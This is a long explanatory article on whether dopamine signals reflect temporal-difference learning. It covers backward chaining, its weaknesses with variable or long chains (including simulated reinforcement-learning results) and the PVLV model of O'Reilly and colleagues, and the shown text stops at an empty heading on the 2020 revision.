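The recording site also matters. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine axons responded to a new odour the first time it was presented, and more strongly than to water. The response to the odour declined over 21 days. Recordings that mixed the two regions would show responses to both cue and reward from the start of training, which could look like the overlap that long traces produce.

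*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports a different order in mice that learned to expect sugar water after a brief tone. With a minute between trials, a dopamine response to the tone appeared after an average of 36 trials, and licking followed about 59 trials later. The dopamine response to the reward grew early in training instead of shrinking.

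### The gradual shift of 2022

Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported that as mice learned that an odour predicted water, the dopamine response moved gradually from the time of the water back towards the odour. Earlier experimenters had failed to find this movement. Amo's team saw it both in the activity of dopamine cells and in dopamine release in the lower striatum. Medical Xpress (2022) quotes their conclusion that the results establish a "long-sought link" between dopamine and the temporal-difference algorithm.

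The response at intermediate times matters because TD(0) predicts a peak that travels through the delay, whereas a long-trace learner does not. The average time of the dopamine signal would also move earlier if one response faded at the water while another grew at the odour, but no error would then have passed through the delay.

*A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) describes small error signals that move back from reward to cue "in some learning tasks". The theory predicts a small signal, so the limitation to some tasks is more important. A fixed delay between one odour and one drop of water gives the learner almost the same sequence of moments on every trial, which is good for backward chaining. Finding the shift there doesn't show that chaining works when the sequence varies, or that other animals learn other tasks in the same way. According to Cone and colleagues,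 another recent experiment again found no such shift.

*Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) provides some evidence from a richer setting, in which rats searched for rewards in a changing maze. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose as they ran towards a reward port, in proportion to the value of each place. A maze suits backward chaining in one respect, because the rat can tell one step from the next by its location and needs no internal clock. Value did spread progressively back along the paths that the rats had taken, as in temporal-difference learning, but it also changed elsewhere in the maze, apparently because the rats inferred it from their knowledge of the layout.

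### Adding up the response

Cone and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't depend on λ. Without discounting, the errors on a trial always add up to the reward, r. With discounting, each value between the cue and the reward enters the sum once multiplied by γ and once with a minus sign, so the total is

r − (1 − γ)ΣV

where ΣV is the sum of the values at all the steps. The total should therefore stay the same or fall during training, and should never exceed the response to the first unexpected reward.

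When Cone and colleagues reanalysed data from several experiments, including Amo's, they found that the total could rise for a while before it fell. One data set came from 96 dopamine neurons that Luke Coddington and Joshua Dudman had recorded at different points in training. The growing reward response in Burke's mice also supports this finding.

This is a more serious problem for temporal-difference learning than a missing bump, because no choice of λ removes it. But the test assumes that the whole dopamine response is a prediction error. The first part of the response to a cue is much the same whatever the cue predicts. If that part grew when the animal began to pay attention to the cue, the total response would rise for reasons unrelated to value. Each point in the data from the 96 neurons also comes from a different neuron, so some of the variation is between cells. Cone and colleagues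 prefer their own model, in which different connections control the responses to the cue and the reward, so the first can grow before the second shrinks.

They also point out that many dopamine neurons, including those in Pan's and Amo's experiments, keep responding to a reward that always follows its cue. A fully trained temporal-difference learner would have no prediction error at that reward, but it is usually hard to know whether the animals had finished learning.

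### Does value reach the first cue through the second?

A dopamine burst that moves earlier doesn't prove that the later prediction trained the earlier one. Mahmud, Petrov and colleagues (2019), in *The serial blocking effect*, looked for evidence of such training in rats' behaviour. They used a foot shock instead of a reward, measured fear by how much the rats froze, and did not record dopamine.

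In the first experiment, one group of rats learned that a 30-second light came before a shock, with a silent 30-second gap in between. The researchers then filled the gap with a clicker. A control group received only this second stage. The light already predicted the shock for the first group, so they learned less about the clicker than the control rats did. This blocking was as strong as in other rats that received the light and clicker together.

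Surprisingly, the control rats froze more to the light on the first test trial, although they had experienced fewer pairings of light and shock. A direct link between light and shock that grew stronger with each trial would not explain this. Mahmud and colleagues attribute it to the value of the clicker. The control rats feared the clicker more, so more fear passed back from it to the light.

A second experiment compared three arrangements:

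- The first cue, then the second cue, then the shock.
- The first cue, then a silent gap, then the shock.
- Both cues together, then a silent gap, then the shock.

Rats in the first group feared the first cue more than rats in the other groups did. Within the first group, rats that froze more to the second cue during training also froze more to the first cue in the test (a correlation of 0.67). Among the rats with only one cue and a gap, the correlation between freezing during the gap and later fear of the cue was much weaker (0.27). With about a dozen rats in each group, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance, so the difference in fear between the groups is the better evidence.

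These results support the claim that one prediction trains another, but they count against the complete serial compound. That representation gives every silent moment its own label, so learning should move back through a silent gap as easily as through a sound. But the rats evidently learned better when a real event filled the gap.

### Feedback and cues in people

In *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues*, Gao, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used scalp electrodes to look for the transfer in 73 adults. They measured the "reward positivity", a positive change in voltage about a quarter of a second after good news. Many researchers think it reflects the effect of positive prediction errors on the midcingulate cortex, near the middle of the brain's inner surface, but it is not a direct measure of dopamine.

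The participants learned by trial and error to choose between two symbols. The better symbol was correct 80 percent of the time in one pair and 70 percent in the other. Gao and colleagues compared the first 120 trials with the last 120.

| Average voltage (microvolts) | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| After positive feedback | 3.45 | 1.73 |
| After negative feedback | 1.92 | 1.10 |
| After the pair of symbols appeared | −2.7 | −1.5 |

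The voltage difference between positive and negative feedback fell from 1.53 to 0.63 microvolts and was no longer statistically significant, while the voltage after the symbols became more positive. Gao and colleagues conclude that the reward positivity disappeared from the feedback and emerged at the cue. "Disappeared" is probably too strong, and temporal-difference learning doesn't require the signal at feedback to vanish. Someone who expects to be right 80 percent of the time should still have a positive prediction error of 0.2 when the feedback is good.

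The result fits the general prediction that errors transfer to cues, but it can't distinguish TD(0) from a learner with long traces, because the study measured nothing between the symbols and the feedback and each half combines 120 trials. The study also had no unrewarded cue for comparison, so growing familiarity with the symbols could account for some of the change at the cue.

The comparison of fast and slow learners is less clear than the main result. If learning drives the transfer, the transfer should happen sooner in fast learners. The slow learners' brain responses differed between good and bad feedback in the first half but not in the second, as expected. The fast learners' responses did not differ in either half, and their response to the symbols changed less than the slow learners' did. Gao and colleagues suggest that the transfer may have happened within the first few dozen trials,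 but averages over 120 trials can't show whether it happened early or the fast learners never responded differently to good and bad feedback.

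## Why backward chaining is unreliable in variable environments

In 2007, O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues argued in *PVLV* that backward chaining works best when a reliable sequence of events leads from the cue to the reward, and that such a sequence is often missing. In their account, a prediction moves back from the reward to the cue through the events between them, so the least reliable link limits the whole chain. They gave the example of a dog that learns that a jingling leash means a walk, even though the owner may first go to the bathroom, turn off the television or check e-mail, and the wait varies from day to day.

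O'Reilly and colleagues, whose PVLV model does not use a chain, accepted that some version of temporal-difference learning might cope with such variation. Backward chaining may go wrong in at least four ways. Learning may be too slow when the chain is long, particular links may recur too rarely, different cues may lead through the same event, and errors in one estimate may pass into the next. Slow learning and accumulating errors come from the method itself, because it trains one estimate on another. The other two problems come mostly from how the learner divides the world into states.

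### Long chains learn slowly

With a fixed learning rate α and the same states on every trial, doubling the length of the chain only doubles the number of trials needed.

Learning is much slower if the learning rate shrinks from trial to trial. With a rate of 1/n on trial n, each state in a chain averages the values that the next state has had, including the zeros from early trials. The coin calculation for a fixed rate still works if the nth toss lands heads with probability 1/n. The expected number of heads after n tosses is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows logarithmically with n. The number of tosses needed to collect k heads therefore grows exponentially with k.

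| Steps from cue to reward | Trials to half the final value, α = 0.1 | Trials to half the final value, rate 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 47 | 57 |
| 10 | 97 | about 8,700 |

In *RUDDER*, a machine-learning paper on delayed rewards, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) cite the exponential result for shrinking learning rates and argue that a fixed rate, α, has a similar problem. They prove that a state i steps before the last one receives its first correction i trials after the last state does, and that this correction is only α^(i+1) times the reward. If α = 0.1, a cue ten steps before the reward is first corrected on the tenth trial, by one ten-billionth of the reward. They conclude that the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the delay.

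The size of the first correction doesn't establish that conclusion. In the table, the same cue exceeds half its final value on trial 97, because the later states keep passing value back on every trial after the tenth. Arjona-Medina and colleagues leave this case out because their argument concerns learners that take a different path through the states each time. If they are right, backward chaining is unreliable mainly because the path varies, and less because the chain is long.

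The method determines how many trials each link takes, but the number of links depends on how the states are chosen, including how long each one lasts.

### Links that seldom recur

Suppose three events separate the jingle from the walk, so the jingle comes four steps before it. If the same three events happen in the same order every day, the jingle's value passes half its final level after 37 walks at α = 0.1. Now suppose each event is drawn at random from its own set of ten possibilities, and the dog treats each possibility as a separate state. Each of these states comes up in one walk out of ten, so on average its value changes a tenth as fast. The jingle's value now takes about 280 walks to pass the halfway point, and with a hundred possibilities for each event it would take about 2,700.

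Some events will also be new. A new event starts with a value of zero, so its arrival produces a negative error, which lowers the value of the event before it. If each intervening event has a 20 percent chance of being new, and the dog has fully learned the values of all the others, each one passes back only 80 percent of its value to the event before it. With three intervening events, the jingle's value settles around 0.8³, or 0.51. With six it is 0.26, and with ten it is 0.11, even though a walk follows the jingle every time.

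One unreliable link doesn't stop the prediction, because value still passes back through it when events follow their usual course. But a long series of fairly reliable links can lose most of the value, since the losses multiply. The image of the weakest link is therefore slightly misleading.

These numbers assume that the television and the e-mail are separate states, with values unrelated to anything else. A dog that registers only "the leash has jingled and we haven't left yet" is in the same state every time, whatever the owner does, and has a short and reliable chain. In that sense, the unreliability comes from the choice of states. But the dog can't know in advance which events it can safely ignore, because it is still trying to learn which ones predict a walk.

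Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested learners in a task with this kind of variation. A simulated agent makes 20 moves on a 15-by-15 grid. If its first two moves are up and then right, it loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end. Any other opening gains 50 points immediately and nothing later. From the third move on, the agent moves at random regardless of what it chooses, so credit for the 150 points has to pass back through a different sequence of squares each time. The temporal-difference learners used eligibility traces with λ = 0.9, so the trace of the second move fades to about 0.15 by the end.

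Another method by the same researchers, which gives the reward at the earlier events that predicted it, learned the task exponentially faster. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the researchers designed the task to show the weakness of the older ones. The result still shows that a fading trace alone isn't enough when the delay is long and the path varies.

Waiting for the final outcome makes some states' estimates noisier, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the number of these states can grow exponentially with the delay.

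### Variable delays in animal experiments

O'Reilly and colleagues cite three studies that varied the time between cue and outcome (Kamin, 1960; Davis, McIntire and Cohen, 1969; Kirkpatrick and Church, 2000). In their summary, the animals learned as well as those trained with a fixed interval. They note that few such experiments exist, and they regard the result as a challenge to any theory based on temporal differences.

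Varying the delay harms a chain much less than varying the events does, so the challenge is weaker than it looks. For example, a learner might have a separate state for each step since the cue, a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting. In one procedure, the reward always comes three steps after the cue starts. In another, it comes after one step on half the trials and after five steps on the rest, so the average delay is the same.

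After ten trials, the cue's value is 0.07 with the fixed delay and 0.33 with the variable one. On trials with a short delay, the reward comes right after the cue's first step and trains it directly, without any chain. With the variable delay, the cue's value then stays near 0.5 until the later steps have gained value too. It eventually reaches 1 in both procedures. The calculation assumes that the learner's clock starts at the cue and that the reward ends the count. Under those assumptions, a one-step learner can handle variable delays without much trouble, so the animals' success is not evidence against it.

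A better test would vary what happens during the delay between tone and juice. One group of animals could receive a random series of lights and sounds, and another group a fixed series. If the animals learn by backward chaining, with each light and sound as a separate state, the group with the random series should learn much more slowly.

The dog with the leash faces both kinds of variation, but it is an everyday observation and not an experiment. A dog that goes out twice a day has 280 walks in less than five months. Its eventual success is compatible with even a slow chain, unless dogs typically learn the meaning of the leash within days. (They may well do so, but the example doesn't include any measurement.)

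O'Reilly and colleagues also suggest testing animals with damage to the prefrontal cortex or the hippocampus. A defender of temporal-difference learning could say that animals cope with variable delays because one of these areas keeps a trace of the cue. Animals with the damage should then behave like TD(0) and do badly when the delay varies, even if the cue stays on until the reward. If they learned normally, that would be a problem for this defence, but less of a problem for a learner with a good internal clock, for the reasons above.

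### Different cues that lead to the same event

Slow learning and rare links can delay a prediction for a very long time, but in some situations backward chaining produces the wrong prediction however long training lasts. Suppose a jingling leash (A) always means a walk, and rattling car keys (B) always mean the owner is leaving alone. In both cases, the owner goes to the door (D) between the cue and the outcome. The two kinds of trial are equally common and randomly ordered, and there is no discounting.

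Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2020), in *A-learning*, a mathematical theory of animal learning built on a one-step rule, give a formula for where the learned value w of an event s ends up:

w(s) → Σ Pr(s′) (u(s′) + w(s′))

The sum runs over every event s′ that can come next. Pr(s′) is the probability of that event, u(s′) is the value it has without any learning, and w(s′) is the value it has acquired. With a walk worth 1, the three values are:

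- The door leads to a walk half the time, so w(D) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.
- The leash always leads to the door, which is worth nothing in itself, so w(A) = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.
- The keys also always lead to the door, so w(B) = 0.5.

The learner values the leash and the keys equally, although the leash is always followed by a walk and the keys never are. If dopamine neurons signalled this learner's errors, they would fire equally to the leash and the keys and not respond to the door. They would also burst at every walk and pause at every departure without one, and more training would not change this. If the two kinds of trial strictly alternate and the learning rate is 0.2, each cue takes on the value that the door acquired on the previous trial, so the keys end up with a higher value than the leash, about 0.56 compared with 0.44.

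This happens because D does not fully describe the situation. What follows D depends on what came before it, as with the bad position in Sutton's board game. A learner would value A and B correctly if it waited for the outcome, or if its eligibility traces did not fade.

The one-step rule also gets them right if the cue stays active until the reward. The learner then has A and D active together before a walk, and B and D active together before a departure without one. Its prediction is the sum of the weights of the active inputs. Consider the weights A = 1, B = 0 and D = 0:

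- On a trial with the leash, the prediction is 1 at the leash and 1 + 0 = 1 at the door. The error at the door is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the error at the walk is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.
- On a trial with the keys, the prediction is 0 at the keys and 0 at the door. No walk follows, so both errors are zero as well.

No other weights make all the errors zero. The error at the door is zero only if adding D doesn't change the prediction, so D must be 0. A must then predict the whole walk, and B must predict nothing. The next table shows how the learner reaches these weights with a learning rate of 0.2, starting from zero and alternating between the leash and the keys.

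| Trials with each cue | A (leash) | B (keys) | D (door) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.65 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| In the limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The door gains value at first because it is present just before every walk. The leash is a better predictor, so the door later loses that value to it through the same competition that produces blocking.

The error rule is the same in both versions, so the fault lies entirely in the states. But with the repair, most of the learning no longer happens through backward chaining. A is still active when the walk begins, so the error at the walk trains A directly, and A's value doesn't have to pass through the door. A Rescorla-Wagner learner with a memory would form a similar direct link between cue and reward.

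The repair has drawbacks too. Some mechanism has to select the leash, rather than the doorbell or the kettle, and keep it in memory. A cue with a single weight for the whole delay also can't predict when the reward will come. Even with a lasting cue, the one-step learner that O'Reilly and colleagues compared with PVLV had trouble with random distractors.

### Errors that build up along the chain

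Suppose now that the states are complete and recur often. A learner may still be unable to fit every value exactly, for example because it stores them all in one neural network, where a change to one value disturbs the others. Each estimate then misses its own target by a small amount. Let V̂(k) be the estimate k steps before the end, V(k) the true value, r the reward at each step and e_k the amount by which the estimate misses its target. With γ = 1,

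V̂(k) = r + V̂(k−1) + e_k

V(k) = r + V(k−1)

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the error in the estimate at step k is the error at step k − 1 plus e_k. Working back to the end of the chain, it is

V̂(k) − V(k) = e_1 + e_2 + … + e_k

If every estimate misses its target by 0.1 in the same direction, the estimate 512 steps from the end is off by about 51. If the misses are random in direction, they partly cancel, and the typical error is 0.1 × √512, or about 2.3. The learner can't detect either problem by checking each estimate against the next one, because each comparison is off by only 0.1.

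*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated combination lock to test whether this happens in practice. The lock has between 256 and 4,096 states in a row, with two possible actions in each. The right action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses one point per step until it reaches the end, so the correct value of a state is minus the number of steps remaining.

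The learners were deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the value of each action in each state. One version trained each estimate on the estimate for the next state. The other added up 64 rewards in a row and then used the estimate 64 states ahead, which shortened the chain of estimates in the longest lock from 4,096 links to 64. Each version learned from the kind of stored data that suited it best.

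As the locks got longer, the one-step version's success rate fell faster than the 64-step version's. Its temporal-difference errors were about the same size, but its estimates were much further from the true values, and the gap grew with distance from the end. The sum above predicts this pattern. Larger networks and slower learning rates helped little or not at all.

Park and colleagues also compared the two approaches on simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm has to solve a puzzle with 20 buttons, where pressing one button changes the state of others. The learners trained only on recordings of random button presses. These contained up to a billion steps, a thousand times more than is usual in such studies. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

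| Recorded steps | Trained on the next step | Trained on the estimate 25 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17 | 0 |
| 10 million | 19 | 40 |
| 100 million | 19 | 71 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 71 |

A thousandfold increase in data made no difference to the one-step learner. Almost all its successes came on one of the five test goals, and it scored zero on the other four. The 25-step learner used the same network and did worse than the one-step learner only when data were scarce. In a larger puzzle with 24 buttons, the one-step learner had a success rate of 16 percent with a billion steps, and the 25-step learner had 36 percent. In a maze task with a simulated humanoid that had to walk, their success rates with 100 million steps were 36 and 91 percent, respectively.

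These learners received exact readings of the objects' positions instead of camera images, so shared or incomplete states are unlikely to explain the difference. When Park and colleagues ran the standard methods on easier versions of the tasks, with 16 buttons or two cubes, the methods generally improved with more data. The problem therefore seems to come from training estimates on other estimates along a long chain, and a better choice of states would not remove it unless it also shortened the chain.

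The number of links is only one obstacle. In a task that involved stacking and moving eight cubes, the one-step learner and its multi-step counterpart both failed on every attempt, even with a billion steps of data. Methods that also divided the task into intermediate goals made some progress. The researchers acknowledge that longer steps reduce the build-up of errors but don't eliminate it. Longer steps also depend on the recorded behaviour being nearly ideal over short stretches, because the learner uses those 25 rewards as recorded.

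Shortening the chain can also discard information. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a learner restricted to segments of fixed length may be unable to tell a good strategy from a bad one. This can happen even with unlimited data in simple environments without randomness.

Accumulating errors probably matter less in conditioning experiments than in these tasks. If each state lasts a tenth of a second, a tone two seconds before juice starts a chain of 20 links, while the shortest lock had 256 states. If each link adds an error of 0.1 in a random direction, the typical total error is about 0.45 after 20 links and 1.6 after 256. An animal that had to connect a choice in the morning with food in the evening would need a far longer chain than any of these locks has, if it passed its predictions back a tenth of a second at a time.

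## The PVLV model, which predicts reward without a chain, 2007 to 2020

In 2007, O'Reilly and colleagues proposed that the brain predicts reward with two systems. The "primary value" system learns to cancel the dopamine burst when an expected reward arrives, and the "learned value" system learns to produce a burst at the cue. The learned value system connects the cue directly to the reward, which avoids the problems of passing a prediction back through a long chain of moments between them. The model's name, PVLV, combines the initials of the two systems, and its inventors pronounce it "Pavlov".

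### The 1999 model of Brown, Bullock and Grossberg

The division into two systems resembles an earlier model by Brown, Bullock and Grossberg. In that model, as O'Reilly and colleagues describe it, a trained cue excites the dopamine neurons through the lower striatum. It also starts a timer inside cells of the upper striatum, which inhibit the dopamine neurons when the reward is due and cancel the burst.

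In the 1999 model, dopamine trains both pathways, so the burst at the cue strengthens the connections that produced it. Each burst makes the next one larger until the connections reach their maximum, and a cue followed by reward half the time ends up as strong as one that is always followed by reward. The model also has trouble with blocking: if a light accompanies a trained tone, the burst that the tone causes should train the light too, but Waelti and colleagues found that this hardly happens in monkeys. O'Reilly's team therefore designed PVLV so that the burst at the cue never trains the system that produces it.

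### The equations

Let r be the reward at a given moment, and let x_i be 1 if input i is active and 0 if not. The primary value system has a weight w_i for each input, and the sum of the active weights, P, is its prediction of the reward at that moment. It follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule at every moment, with learning rate α_P:

Δw_i = α_P (r − P) x_i

The learned value system has its own weights u_i, which add up to L. It follows a similar rule, but only some of the time:

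Δu_i = α_L (r − L) x_i if r > θ or P > θ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold θ restricts this learning to moments when a reward is present or expected. Without it, the system would learn from the absence of juice at the start of the tone, and the tone would lose its value. The condition P > θ also lets the system learn when an expected reward fails to come. The reward itself trains L, so the tone can keep gaining value after the primary value system has cancelled the burst at the juice.

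A third quantity, S, is a slow copy of L. It follows the same rule with a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.05. The dopamine signal is

δ = (L − S) + (r − P) if r > θ or P > θ

δ = L − S otherwise

The tone may stay on for seconds, but dopamine neurons respond to it only briefly. In the 2007 model, the connections from an active input weaken immediately, so L drives a burst only when an input changes.

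### An early trial and a late trial

Suppose again that a tone starts at step 1 and one unit of juice arrives at step 5. The tone stays on until the juice comes, and a separate clock signals to the primary value system when step 5 arrives. Let α_L be 0.2 and α_P be 0.1, and ignore S for now.

On the first trial, the tone has no effect because L is 0. The juice then produces a burst of 1 − 0 = 1. The tone is still on, so its learned value rises to 0.2, while the primary value system's prediction for step 5 rises to 0.1. On the second trial, the tone already causes a burst of 0.2. In the one-step chain with the same learning rate, the tone's value first rose above zero on the fourth trial.

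| During trial | Burst at the tone | Steps between | Burst at the juice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| 21 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.12 | 1.11 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

If the experimenter leaves out the juice on trial 41, the signal at step 5 is 0 − 0.99 = −0.99, which corresponds to a pause.

The sum of the two bursts rises above 1 and then falls back, because the cue's burst grows faster than the juice's burst shrinks. This matches the temporary rise that Cone and colleagues found in recordings. The match is probably the best evidence for two systems over one, if the whole dopamine response is a prediction error.

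The learned value system has to learn faster than the primary value system, or extinction fails. Suppose the threshold θ is 0.2 and the juice stops after full training. With the rates above, P falls below θ after 16 trials, when L is down to 0.03. With the rates swapped, P falls below θ after eight trials, and L stays at 0.43 because the learned value system no longer learns from the missing juice.

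The slow copy S is harder to reconcile with the recordings. It lets the model respond to changes in a cue's value, since L falls faster than S when a cue becomes less reliable. But S eventually catches up with L, so under the published equations the burst at a reliable cue halves after about 700 rewarded trials and almost disappears after 5,000. *Neural mechanisms of acquired phasic dopamine responses in learning* (Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, 2010) cites recordings from monkeys in which the burst fell to between 50 and 75 percent of its peak but persisted over tens of thousands of trials.

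### Where the parts might be in the brain

O’Reilly and colleagues assigned each part of the model to a brain area.

| Part of the model | Role | Proposed location |
|---|---|---|
| r | Excites dopamine neurons when a reward arrives | Lateral hypothalamus |
| P | Cancels the burst at an expected reward | "Patch" neurons of the lower striatum |
| L | Excites dopamine neurons at a trained cue | Central nucleus of the amygdala |
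| S | Slowly reduces the burst at a familiar cue | "Patch" neurons of the lower striatum |

The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, helps control hunger and thirst. The amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, is best known for its role in fear.

The evidence for the amygdala's role is fairly good. Hazy and colleagues describe neurons in its central nucleus that at first respond only to reward and later respond to a cue paired with reward. Stimulating the central nucleus can make dopamine neurons fire. Rats with damage there before training don't learn to orient towards a light that predicts food, but rats that have already learned to do this continue after the damage. This fits the idea that the central nucleus provides a teaching signal and does not control the movement.

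The evidence for the striatum is more circumstantial. In one set of recordings, 10 to 15 percent of neurons in the lower striatum gradually increased their firing before an expected event, and for most of these the event was a reward. Neurons there also connect to the dopamine neurons, but when Hazy and colleagues wrote, nobody had shown that the patch neurons in particular do.

The model predicts that if the central amygdala is damaged, dopamine neurons will never start to fire at the cue. If the lower striatum is damaged instead, they should start to fire at the cue but also keep firing at the reward. A theory with a single error signal gives no obvious reason why the responses to the cue and the reward would change separately.

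### Simulations with random delays and distractors

O'Reilly and colleagues compared PVLV with TD(0) in two simulated tasks. In the first, a random number of distractors, up to 3, 6 or 12, came between the cue and the reward. More random distractors filled the time between trials. The chance of reward after the cue was 1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1. They tried a range of learning rates and discount factors for TD(0) and reported the best results, averaging the burst at the cue over ten runs.

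TD(0) learned about the cue when delays were short and rewards were common. It stopped producing a consistent burst as delays got longer and rewards rarer. PVLV still produced a consistent burst with up to 12 distractors and a 10 percent chance of reward.

The second task, a simplified version of one that the team used to study working memory, had nested cues. An outer cue, A or B, determined which inner cue would bring reward, X after A or Y after B. Between one and four inner events followed each outer cue, some of them distractors, and rewards could arrive at several points while the outer cue still applied. PVLV again produced a much more reliable burst at the outer cue.

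TD(0) had some help from the cue in the first task and the outer cue in the second, which stayed active until the end, and in the first task it also had a set of units that counted the steps since the cue. It had no eligibility trace, but O'Reilly and colleagues argue that a trace would not affect a cue that was active throughout. They are largely right about the cue's own weight, since its input is still on when the reward comes. But a trace would have helped the counting units, each of which is active for only one step. The researchers object that a trace blurs the signal as well as the noise, and that its best length depends on the delay.

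A bigger problem is the use of burst size to compare the two learners. In temporal-difference learning, a cue's value should be lower when the reward is distant or unlikely. Suppose γ is 0.9 and each distractor adds one step of delay. With up to three distractors and a 50 percent chance of reward, the correct value of the cue is about 0.41. With up to 12 distractors and a 10 percent chance, it is about 0.05. A perfect learner's burst would therefore shrink by about seven eighths, so some of the decline in TD(0)'s burst is correct. A fairer test would measure how reliably each learner distinguished the cue from the control stimulus, which never predicted reward.

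A flaw in how PVLV learns also helps explain its success with rare rewards. If the chance of reward is 10 percent, P stays near 0.1 or below. With a threshold above that, the learned value system learns only from rewarded trials. By the published equations, L then climbs to the full value of the reward, as if the reward were certain. But Fiorillo and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in macaques fire less to a picture that rarely brings juice than to one that always does.

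The animal experiments that inspired the simulations varied the delay, but the first simulation varied the delay and the distractors together, so we can't tell from it which of the two TD(0) failed to handle. O'Reilly and colleagues claim only that PVLV is robust without any special additions, and the simulations support that claim better than they support the stronger claim that chaining can't work.

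### What PVLV needs instead of a chain

PVLV can learn about a cue only if the cue, or a memory of it, is active when the reward arrives. In trace conditioning, another system therefore has to hold the cue in memory. O'Reilly and colleagues cite experiments in which damage to the hippocampus or the prefrontal cortex impaired trace conditioning but not delay conditioning, as the model predicts.

In their simulations the researchers kept the cue active by hand. A larger model by the same group uses PVLV's dopamine signal to learn what to hold in memory. This seems circular, because the jingle of the leash causes a burst only after the dog has remembered it until a walk, but the dog needs the burst to learn that the jingle is worth remembering. Random exploration could start the process, but it might take a long time if there are many things to remember.

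The model also needs a clock, because the primary value system has to cancel the burst at the right moment. The simulations used essentially the complete serial compound, though PVLV depends on it less than a chain does. If the clock is poor, the burst at the reward persists, but the cue still gains value normally.

Because PVLV has no chain, it does not add up future rewards. Its learned value system moves L towards the size of the reward present, so three separate drops of juice give a cue the same value as one drop. Delay does not change the value either, as long as the memory lasts. In monkeys, however, the response to a cue shrinks as the delay grows, and in the task with several chances of reward it closely followed the discounted sum of future rewards. Both results follow from the definition of value in temporal-difference learning, but PVLV would need an extra mechanism to explain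 each.

Cues in series pose a similar difficulty. In the monkeys' two-light task with a fixed gap, few neurons fired to the go light. But in PVLV, the go light is still on or in memory when the juice arrives, so it should keep its value and still trigger a burst. Hazy and colleagues suggested that the earlier light might trigger an inhibitory signal timed to cancel the burst at the later one. That could work, but it would mean that one cue predicts another, a kind of prediction the original model did not include.

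### Second-order and third-order conditioning

Because a burst at the cue cannot train the learned value system, PVLV treats second-order conditioning as a separate process from ordinary conditioning. In temporal-difference learning, when an experimenter pairs a light with a trained tone, the burst at the tone gives the light its own value. In PVLV, that burst instead trains other parts of the brain, which may connect the light to the animal's response or to the memory of the tone.

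The two theories therefore predict different results if the experimenter later extinguishes the tone. In PVLV, the light can excite dopamine neurons only by calling up the tone, so it should stop triggering a burst. In temporal-difference learning, the light has its own stored value and should still trigger one. O'Reilly and colleagues knew of no experiment that had measured this.

Behavioural evidence does not decide between temporal-difference learning and PVLV. In 1972, Ross Rizley and Robert Rescorla found that extinguishing the first cue did not usually weaken the response to the second-order cue. Temporal-difference learning predicts this directly. PVLV can accommodate it if the second-order cue has become connected to the response itself, since the animal could then respond to that cue without a dopamine burst.

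Lesions offered better support. In 1996, Tammy Hatfield and colleagues found that second-order conditioning in rats was impaired by damage to the basolateral amygdala but not by damage to the neighbouring central nucleus. PVLV predicts this if the central nucleus is its learned value system. Maes and colleagues prevented second-order conditioning by suppressing dopamine at the trained cue. Their result fits both PVLV and temporal-difference learning, because in both theories the dopamine burst at that cue drives learning.

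O'Reilly and colleagues also predicted that third-order conditioning, in which a second-order cue trains yet another cue, should be weak or absent. They found no report of it. They found only two publications that discussed it, and both suggested that it is very weak if it exists. They argued that temporal-difference learning predicts third-order conditioning as readily as second-order conditioning.

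That argument leaves out extinction. In the earlier example of second-order conditioning, the light's value peaked at 0.41 because the tone lost value on every trial without juice. If the experimenter then pairs a third cue with the light alone, the same calculation gives that cue a peak of 0.41 × 0.41, or 0.17. A fourth would reach 0.07. Temporal-difference learning therefore also predicts weak third-order conditioning unless the experimenter keeps retraining the earlier cues. Published reports may also be lacking because few people have looked for third-order conditioning.

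### The 2010 revision

Hazy and colleagues added a third source of dopamine, novelty. Every stimulus starts with a novelty value N of 1, which shrinks each time the stimulus appears. A new sight or sound therefore causes a burst before it has predicted anything, which makes the larger model more likely to hold it in memory. This offers a way around a circular problem, since the model must remember a cue to learn its value but remembers only cues that already have value. The novelty term also fits the bursts that dopamine neurons produce in response to novel stimuli.

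The revision also changed how the model keeps its bursts brief. Tiring connections had made it hard for the model to distinguish between cues, and neurons in the central amygdala actually fire for as long as the cue lasts. The new dopamine signal is the change from one moment to the next:

δ(t) = (r − P)(t) − (r − P)(t−1) if r is present or P is far enough from neutral

δ(t) = (L − S + N)(t) − (L − S + N)(t−1) otherwise

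The lower line makes the burst at the cue a change in value, much as in temporal-difference learning. Hazy and colleagues point out that this change does not train the learned value system, so there is still no chain. They also accept that temporal-difference learning with λ near 1 makes many of the same predictions as PVLV. They object that the chain adds almost nothing when traces are that long, so a model of the brain might as well omit it.

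Hazy and colleagues cite in support a result from pigeons, which will peck at a light that signals food even though pecking has no effect on the food. In four experiments, Arthur Tomie trained pigeons with a green light, then added a white line to it. The birds later pecked at the line alone from the first test, so blocking had failed. Hazy and colleagues explain that the green light still caused a burst at its onset, which could train pecking at the line. Their explanation distinguishes learning about reward from learning a movement, but it doesn't favour PVLV over temporal-difference learning, which also predicts a burst at the green light.

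### The 2020 revision

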